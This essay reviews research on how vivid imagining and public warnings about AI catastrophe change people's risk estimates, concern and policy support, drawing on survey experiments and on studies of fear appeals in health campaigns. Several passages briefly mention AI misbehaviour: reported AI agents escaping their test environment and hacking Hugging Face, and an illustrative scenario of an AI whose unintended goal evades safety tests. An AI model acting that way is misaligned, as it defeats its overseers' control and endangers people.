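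Even if imagining a catastrophe makes it seem more likely, people may not rank the issue higher. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 percent, but the median person said it would have to reach 30 percent to deserve the very highest priority. Another group of Americans ranked eight problems and on average placed extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

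The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. It is easy to agree when the question doesn't mention other uses for the money.

The question about the city roughly halved the probability at which people said extinction should come first, but it did not detectably change how they would divide resources between extinction and problems such as health care and education. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some took a 10 to 15 minute lesson in *expected value*, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The lesson did not change their priorities, but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, which the researchers had not intended.

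People's priorities may be fairly fixed, or they may depend on beliefs that the researchers did not measure, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now. A campaigner could argue that both experiments relied on arithmetic, which fails to move people. Coleman and colleagues did not test a vivid scene, so one might still change people's priorities. But their results show that someone can change their mind about the numbers and still put health care first.

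### A longer story can feel more likely

For some dangers, researchers can check whether imagining them makes people's beliefs more or less accurate. In 2021, Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risk, according to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. Researchers can compare beliefs about a pandemic with infection figures, but nobody has such figures for AI catastrophe, so the case for or against imagining it has to rest on how people reason.

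One well-known error comes from the way stories work. Suppose someone tells this one:

1. A company builds an AI system that outperforms its own researchers.
2. The system has a goal that nobody intended.
3. Safety tests fail to reveal the goal.
4. The company connects the system to the internet.
5. The system finds a way to kill people on a huge scale.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

If a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of 6, or about 26 percent.

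Now the storyteller adds that the system copies itself to computers abroad, and that it kills people with an engineered virus. If each of these steps also has an 80 percent chance, the eight-step story has about a 17 percent chance. Extra details can never make a story more likely, because whenever all eight things happen, the original six happen too. But the longer story may well feel more plausible, since it is easier to picture and explains how people die. Someone who therefore judges it more likely commits what psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The LessWrong essay about grasping AI risk on an emotional level encourages this error by telling readers to add details that make the scene more plausible.

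The low probability of one story doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because there may be other ways for it to happen. Sceptics sometimes overlook this when they conclude from this kind of calculation that the fear of AI is just an elaborate story. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 5 percent chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77 percent. A person could therefore find every story far-fetched and still reasonably put the chance that at least one of them happens at about 23 percent.

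This reply also has weaknesses. If all five routes require an AI system with goals that nobody chose, they are not independent, and the total could be much lower, down to 5 percent if they always occur together. A worrier can also keep inventing routes, and twenty independent routes at 5 percent each give 64 percent. Someone who has just spent an evening picturing a route may also overestimate its probability by giving it 5 percent. The sceptic's result is equally sensitive to the probabilities chosen, because six steps at 95 percent each give 74 percent. Both sides have to justify their probabilities, and picturing the event vividly doesn't help them do that.

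### If you expect to be alarmed later, why not now?

Carlsmith worries about the opposite error, failing to take seriously a danger that people already expect. He noticed that whenever a company released a more capable AI model, many people who hadn't been worried became much more worried. This makes sense for people who were surprised by the progress, but some had expected it and still felt alarmed when it arrived.

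He includes himself. He had expected AI models to improve fast and had already spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but part of him had failed to imagine that people would simply talk to a clever AI. He felt something shift when he first spoke to a smarter system and it answered in a very human-sounding voice. He compares this to young men who join an army knowing that some of their friends will die, but who take it in only when they reach the trenches. He used to think that his lack of fear might be a sign that the argument for AI risk was wrong. He now gives that lack of fear less weight, because feelings respond so poorly to events that haven't happened yet.

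His argument relies on a rule about *credence*, which is the probability that a person gives to a claim. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their present credence equals their expected future credence, meaning the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* the example is GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent, and if it isn't, you will put it at 10 percent. Your credence today should be:

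0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

You can predict that your credence will probably rise from 42 to 50 percent without being inconsistent, because a 20 percent chance of a 32-point fall balances the 80 percent chance of an 8-point rise (0.2 × 32 = 0.8 × 8).

If you have an 80 percent chance of seeing the scary model, and your credence would be 10 percent otherwise, your credence today depends on how you expect to react to seeing it. If you would be at 50 percent, and would stand by that judgment, you should already be at 42 percent (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Imagining the model from a comfortable distance, you might mistakenly guess that it would take you only to 20 percent, which would put your credence today at 18 percent (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%).

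The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Your credence has at most a 50 percent chance of ever doubling and at most a 10 percent chance of ever growing tenfold. Suppose you put the risk at 1 percent but think there is a 60 percent chance that you will later put it at 2 percent. Your expected future credence is then at least 1.2 percent, which contradicts the 1 percent you started with.

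In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. These figures implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would put the danger at only about 8 percent. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

It is sometimes reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you. If there isn't, you will see a sign saying so a mile ahead. Your chance of dying is 8 percent now, and it will probably rise to 10 percent when you have gone a mile and seen no sign. Similarly, someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely but probably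 survivable can expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches.

A harder objection is that the later fear may be mistaken. People with a phobia of flying know they will feel sure the plane is going to crash once they are on it, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the danger today because of that. Carlsmith agrees, and says that which self to trust is a matter of judgment. On AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will know much more about how the technology turned out.

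This reason doesn't apply to someone who only imagines the future. The future Carlsmith will have seen the new AI system, but a person who pictures it knows no more about it than before. They may discover that they would be terrified, which is useful if their present estimate assumes they would stay calm, but they still have to ask whether the terror would be justified. The experiments on imagining give them some reason to doubt that it would be, because picturing an event can raise both anxiety and the event's apparent likelihood without any new evidence.

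A fair version of the exercise would also have you picture good news, such as a long stall in AI progress or researchers learning to detect deception in AI systems, and ask how far your estimate would fall. The same limits apply to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99 percent should think there is at most a 1 percent chance that they will ever drop to 99 percent. Carlsmith says that making the catastrophe vivid isn't always productive, and that the right approach varies from person to person.

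His own estimate still goes up and down. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that their estimate depends on which part. A reader of the essay pointed out that regular swings are hard to reconcile with consistent beliefs. If your beliefs are consistent, you should expect less than a half-percent chance of going from 20 percent up to 30 and back ten times in a row. Someone who reaches 30 percent every evening after picturing the catastrophe and returns to 20 by morning is probably responding to the exercise rather than to anything they have learned about AI.

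## What have experiments with AI warnings found?

Since 2016, researchers and campaigners have shown people articles, videos, headlines and talks about dangerous AI and measured how their survey answers changed. In most of these studies, average worry or the average estimate of the danger rose. The size of the increase depended a good deal on how the researchers asked, and hardly any studies checked whether the change lasted or led people to act.

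### Far more people have now heard the warning

Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, has been asking Americans to name three events that could wipe out humanity within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. In December 2022, 7 percent named AI, robots or computers. The share rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. The organisation's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published in 2026 after a summer of news about AI agents escaping control, put the share at 34 percent.

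The Observatory recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they are not a representative sample of the country. It calls the method rough and gives little importance to the 34 percent figure alone. The trend is more informative because the question stayed the same.

The date of an experiment matters because most participants in 2022 had not thought about AI causing extinction, whereas many in 2026 have already reacted to the idea. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI companies now hear these warnings more as a safety alarm and less as a thought experiment about probabilities. An article that alarmed people in 2022 might have less effect now because they have heard the warning before, or more effect because the news has made it believable.

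### How much do estimates rise?

The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first experiment in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. Each group read or watched a news item about AI and extinction. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, according to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, and videos had more effect than articles.

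An increase of nearly seven points in a few minutes is large, but the experiment had no control group. Everyone answered a question, saw a warning and answered the same question again, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the increase the warning caused. For example, if the average had risen by four points among people who read an article about gardening instead, because they felt they ought to give a new answer, only about three of the seven points would be due to the warning.

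A less formal survey shows that this problem can be serious. Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the probability again. Grace and Young introduced one of the eleven, a decoy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated the decoy third most compelling. It was third worst at raising estimates, but overall its results looked much like those of the real arguments.

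In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. People who entered their answers with a slider changed them more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because a button for "less than 1 percent" made a low answer seem acceptable.

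In the first round, by contrast, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. Grace and Young had printed counterarguments under each argument in that round, and they think this explains the drop, since estimates rose overall in the rounds without them. In ordinary life, people usually hear a warning and a rebuttal within days of each other, so experiments that present only the warning may exaggerate its effect. Grace and Young call their poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis, so their figures are more useful for questioning other studies than for establishing how much people change their estimates.

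Far more people report a change when they are asked directly whether their views have changed. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post from around the start of Donald Trump's second term, describes a pilot in which people read about catastrophic AI risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. Concern and estimated probability are different outcomes, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 79 percent and the 20 percent whose estimates rose in Grace and Young's poll. The question itself probably contributes, because people who have just read about catastrophic risks and are asked whether they are more concerned can easily guess the expected answer.

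The earliest experiment handled this problem better than several later ones. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read one of five long essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether people live in a computer simulation. Half the participants rated their concern only after reading, so they had no earlier answer to adjust. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and readers of each AI essay ended up more concerned than those who had read the placebo. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effects. One reader objected that people who liked Alexander might have agreed with his essays to be polite. The placebo can't rule this out, because it wasn't about AI risk. His audience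 was also unusual, since only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate about AI risk.

These studies suggest that a warning raises people's estimates and concern, but by much less than the increases measured without a control group. An increase of half a point out of ten would not make Ruth, who thinks extinction fairly likely and does nothing about it, lie awake as Colin does.

### Fear, hope and support for policy

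In 2023, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for an Oxford master's dissertation on the tone of AI warnings. Three groups read an article explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

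The fear article raised risk perception the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group 2 percent chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article, or about 6 people compared with 27 if the groups were equal in size. The share who chose 1 was a third as large among readers of the fear article as in the control group, so the article affected some people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger entirely, as well as those who were already worried.

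The articles affected support for two policies differently. Roniger asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and about a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles raised support for the agency. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work and found the article more credible, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a pause rose most after the fear article. People who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to, which makes sense if hope means believing that the problem is already being handled well.

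Roniger used *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for estimating how much of a text's effect passes through something else, such as fear. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the articles, because she randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions. Someone's existing belief that AI is dangerous may have led them both to feel more fear and to support a pause. She also used only one article of each kind, so a difference attributed to hope could be due to a well-chosen example. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

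The Existential Risk Observatory's second experiment, in April 2023, also found more support for a pause after participants read or watched one of seven news items. The average share who said that AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24 to 39 percent, according to *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. Support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22 to 35 percent. This experiment had no control group either, and several of the news items explicitly argued for a pause, so participants were partly repeating what they had just been told.

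People may support AI rules without fearing a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran *dial tests*, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they react while listening to a message. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people in the first round supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives responded better to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. If this holds for the wider public, campaigners may be able to build support for safety testing without frightening people.

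### Do vivid stories cause more concern?

Tabi Ward and colleagues came closest to testing vividness. In June 2023, they used ChatGPT to draft short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI that helps to design chemical weapons. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

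Every kind of story raised concern, and stories about an individual raised it slightly more. The difference was 0.06 points on the concern scale (b = -.06, p = .016), which is unlikely to be due to chance but too small to matter much in any one reader. Participants also rated how vivid the stories were and how controllable the risk seemed. In a mediation analysis, vividness accounted for most of the difference (-.04 of the -.06) and perceived control for almost none.

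One chart caption in the study contradicts this by saying that people found the stories about individuals less vivid. The caption is probably a mistake. Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness raises concern, and the negative figure for vividness fits that conclusion only if the statistical stories were less vivid than the stories about individuals. If they were more vivid, the figure would mean that vividness lowers concern.

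Most of the stories came from news reports of harm that had already happened, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to imagining extinction. The exception was a hypothetical story about someone killed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, which was also the most compelling. That is encouraging for people who want to describe future disasters, but a story about one poisoned person leaves out what makes extinction different, as does the scene of friends dying at a party.

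Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the texts differed in too many ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts either a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Any difference between the groups could be due to the argument, the author, the topic or the vividness.

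The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 experiment included the most alarming text in any of these studies, a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the article raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. But it raised their concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly less than the 1.5 points for a calmer article in *The Economist*. Each item had only 50 readers, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The result is at most a hint that the text that most increases people's estimates may not be the one that worries them most.

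None of these experiments asked people to close their eyes and picture a catastrophe, and none compared a vivid account of extinction with a dry account of the same event.

### What makes a warning believable?

Readers found Roniger's fear article less credible than the hopeful one. The fear raised their perception of risk, but the lower credibility offset part of that increase. A more frightening article might therefore have less effect if readers stop trusting it.

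The Observatory suspected that trust in the source also mattered. More than 80 percent of participants at least somewhat trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, but only about 58 percent trusted Fox News, whose two items raised concern least. This may partly reflect who took part, as one reader pointed out that Prolific's users lean liberal and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The items also differed in content, and the Fox video was about the White House's response to worries about AI. Trust can't explain all the results, because that video still raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did.

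Many people who warn about AI point out that experts are worried, but this was the least effective of the eleven arguments in Grace and Young's poll. The argument said that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5 percent, on human extinction. Participants' own estimates had averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. A reader suggested that the argument did poorly because many participants learned from it that experts were less worried than they were, which may have reassured them.

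In the first round of Engagious's dial tests, an appeal to authority also failed to convince conservatives, though liberals found it fairly convincing. Engagious told participants that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. For the second round, it replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says that catastrophes that had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed real.

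This is the most recent evidence on how the public reacts to a warning, and it fits the idea that people are moved by events they can picture, but it is weak. The summary gives no scores or group sizes, and nobody assigned people at random to hear about the executives or the hack. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood. People in the second round then mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so they may have been drawing on images from fiction as much as on the incident. A cheap experiment could test the idea properly by assigning people at random to read about either a real incident or an expert's warning.

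### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

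Before and after a public event, 89 audience members estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so someone who moved from 45 to 55 percent would count as unchanged.

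Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The figure of 89 comes from one person who had heard nothing before. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The difference between newcomers and people who had heard a great deal is better supported. It has at least two possible explanations: newcomers may have learned the most, or they may have been the least able to spot weak points in a polished case. Before the talk, people's estimates were unrelated to how much they knew. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and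 Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow some of the counterarguments, such as the point that AI models trained on human writing may be easier to align with human values.

People also became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more certain. The rise in confidence shows that the talk was convincing, but not whether it made anyone's estimate more accurate. A persuasive speaker can also make an audience more certain of a falsehood, and nobody can check a probability of extinction against the facts.

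Before the talk, 93 percent of this self-selected audience already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. The audience's median probability estimate started at about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, also had an interest in the outcome. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some social pressure to report a higher figure after the talk, although the survey was anonymous.

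If warnings generally change newcomers' views most, they should have a smaller effect now that more people have heard them. Alexander's experiment offers only weak evidence that newcomers change most. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers with a little familiarity and by 0.5 points among all readers, a difference he did not consider large.

### Do warnings of doom distract from present harms?

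Some critics argue that talk about extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

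The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, but this result was not reliable under the stricter standard Hoes and Gilardi set because they were testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real.

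Reading about extinction hardly changed people's ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The second experiment gave the critics the most support, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed the stricter standard, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or jobs.

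Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. But their main questions asked what AI was capable of, how likely each outcome was and how significant its impact would be. These questions measure perceived risk rather than worry, and people can, like Colin, worry a lot about something they think unlikely. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything that sounded bad, or had trouble feeling how much worse it would be if everyone died.

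In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments tested individuals who had read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders have fixed budgets and limited staff, so they could still neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. It says the effect on regulators' attention remains an open question. Campaigners also have to decide which subject will win more support, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk will not build the public movement its authors want.

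### What did people do afterwards?

In several experiments, participants reported what they intended to do. Those who read Roniger's fear or hope articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months. Participants who felt strong fear or strong hope also reported stronger intentions. In the Observatory's second experiment, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after a CNN item or Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 after the Fox article. No such referendum was planned, so participants could say they would vote without having to follow through.

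Researchers can easily record real actions in an online survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with an AI model about one of eight British petitions. They could then sign the real petition through a pop-up window with their own name and email address. In one of the two experiments, they could also donate part of their payment or raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking repeatedly at £0.03 a click. Clicking is a good measure because it takes effort and people can stop whenever they like. The study did not test AI warnings, but researchers could use the same pop-up window after a vivid or a dry account of an AI catastrophe.

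Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their experiments, including signing a petition. Their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, and they report no result for the petition.

Of these studies, only Alexander's surveyed its participants again later. A month after people had read the essays, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained, so it lasted longer than a mood would. Readers of the AI essays were also still more concerned than those who had read the placebo. But more than a third of participants had dropped out, with 3,627 taking the first survey and 2,347 the second. One reader wondered whether some had stayed away because they found the subject nauseating. Alexander replied that the increase had appeared within the first survey, before anyone could drop out. That supports the initial half-point rise, but it doesn't show that the rise lasted, since people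 who had become upset or lost interest could be missing from the second survey.

None of these studies checked whether a warning had harmed anyone. Roniger asked which emotions people felt while reading, which could identify readers who were frightened at the time but not those still sleeping badly a week later. Reading a long essay by a favourite blogger is also much milder than picturing one's friends dying, so even if these studies had found no harm, that would not show that the party scene is safe.

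| Study and date | Beliefs, feelings and intentions measured | Actual behaviour | Last measurement | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2016 | Risk perception, concern | None reported | One month later | None reported |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | Risk perception, policy support | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Risk perception, concern, policy support, stated intention | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
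| Roniger, 2023 | Emotion, risk perception, policy support, stated intention | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
| Ward and colleagues, stories written in 2023 | Concern | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | Risk perception, feelings towards AI, policy support | Petition, with no result in the article | Same survey | None reported |
| Grace and Young, 2024 | Risk perception | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
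| *Effective AI Outreach*, around 2025 | Concern, policy support | None reported | Same survey | None reported |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, March 2026 | Risk perception, confidence, agreement that the risk should be a global priority | None reported | Same evening | None reported |
| Engagious, July and August 2026 | Reactions while listening, policy support | None reported | Same session | None reported |

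## When does fear lead to action, and when to avoidance?

Health officials used fear to encourage safer habits long before anyone campaigned about AI, so researchers know much more about warnings of AIDS, smoking and cancer than about warnings of extinction. They noticed early on that frightening health warnings can fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described in a well-known 1953 study. Some people stopped paying attention, some became aggressive towards whoever was warning them, and some avoided the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger. Later researchers tried to predict who would react defensively and who would follow the advice.

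### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the *extended parallel process model* in 1992. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a person responds to a warning:

1. They judge the threat, which means both its *severity* (how bad the harm would be) and their own *susceptibility* (how likely they are to suffer it). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
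2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the recommended action. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the action would work, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that they can carry it out.
3. If they think they can avert the threat, they try to deal with the danger, and a greater threat makes them try harder.
4. If they think they can't, they deal with their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or get angry with the people they blame for it or with the person who warned them.

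Trying to reduce fear can make people less likely to protect themselves from the danger. For example, someone who copes with a fear of AIDS by denying that it could affect them won't ask a partner to use a condom.

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposes a model in which fear itself leads people to reject a message, while their judgements about the threat and the remedy persuade them. The LessWrong essayist gives fear a larger role, hoping that strong feeling will drive people to act.

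People are unlikely to use even a good remedy if they don't feel threatened. In 1988 American health authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, largely because they assumed their homes had less radon than average.

### Two readers of the same leaflet

Witte also suggests scoring an audience by adding up people's answers about efficacy and subtracting their answers about the threat. A positive score predicts that someone will deal with the danger, and a negative score that they will deal with their fear instead.

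Suppose Irene and Tomasz get a leaflet warning that AI could kill everyone. It asks them to phone their member of Congress in support of a law requiring AI companies to test their systems for safety. They then rate eight statements from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely).

| Statement | Irene | Tomasz |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill me (susceptibility) | 5 | 5 |
| It could happen within 20 years (susceptibility) | 5 | 5 |
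| Nothing worse could happen (severity) | 7 | 7 |
| Humanity would never recover (severity) | 7 | 7 |
| Threat total | 24 | 24 |
| The law would make a catastrophe much less likely (response efficacy) | 6 | 2 |
| Calls from voters would help to pass it (response efficacy) | 6 | 1 |
| I know how to make the call (self-efficacy) | 7 | 6 |
| I could find the time (self-efficacy) | 6 | 5 |
| Efficacy total | 25 | 14 |
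| Efficacy minus threat | +1 | -10 |

Irene and Tomasz are equally alarmed. The model predicts that Irene will phone, and that Tomasz will throw the leaflet away or decide that its writers are exaggerating. He knows how to call and has the time, but he thinks calling would be pointless.

Suppose a more frightening leaflet raises both of Irene's susceptibility answers to 6 but doesn't change her view of the law. Her threat total becomes 26 and her score falls to -1. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the *critical point*. The model predicts that past this point Irene will stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing her fear, so the more frightening leaflet would lose her support.

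The formula has two weaknesses. First, someone with a threat total of 8 and an efficacy total of 14 would score +6, which is higher than Irene's score, although Witte's model predicts that this person will feel little concern and do nothing. The score therefore makes sense only for people who already feel threatened. Second, Witte converts real answers into distances from the sample's average, which makes the average score zero in any audience. Even if nearly everyone felt helpless, some people would still get positive scores because they felt less helpless than the rest.

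Witte tried the formula on 40 students who had read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes towards condoms, but the difference in intentions to use them could have been due to chance. Witte calls these results preliminary, and they are weak evidence that weighing threat against efficacy affects attitudes or intentions, because people who believe that condoms work will probably think well of them however frightened they are.

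### What 248 samples showed

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or none.

On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got a frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. Fear itself rose much more, by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it.

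Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages have less effect when they don't tell people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. The data did not support the stronger claim that such messages backfire. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43. Fear also worked better when the message recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when it recommended something people had to keep doing, such as exercising.

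There was no sign of a critical point. Across 21 samples comparing high fear with moderate fear, the average difference was -0.05, with an interval from -0.34 to 0.24. More fear neither helped nor hurt on average, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. The comparison also didn't separate out people like Irene, whose belief in the remedy only just outweighs the threat.

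Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion is about averages, and some individual experiments have backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Small experiments can also give odd results by chance. In an exercise experiment with 40 women in each comparison, fear had a very large effect (1.42) when the message did not mention efficacy and a slightly negative one (-0.11) when it assured the women that they could exercise.

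### Telling people that the remedy works

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they explained that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no clear difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without it). Many campaigns try to make action easy, for example by providing a phone number and a script, but these results give some reason to think that this isn't enough.

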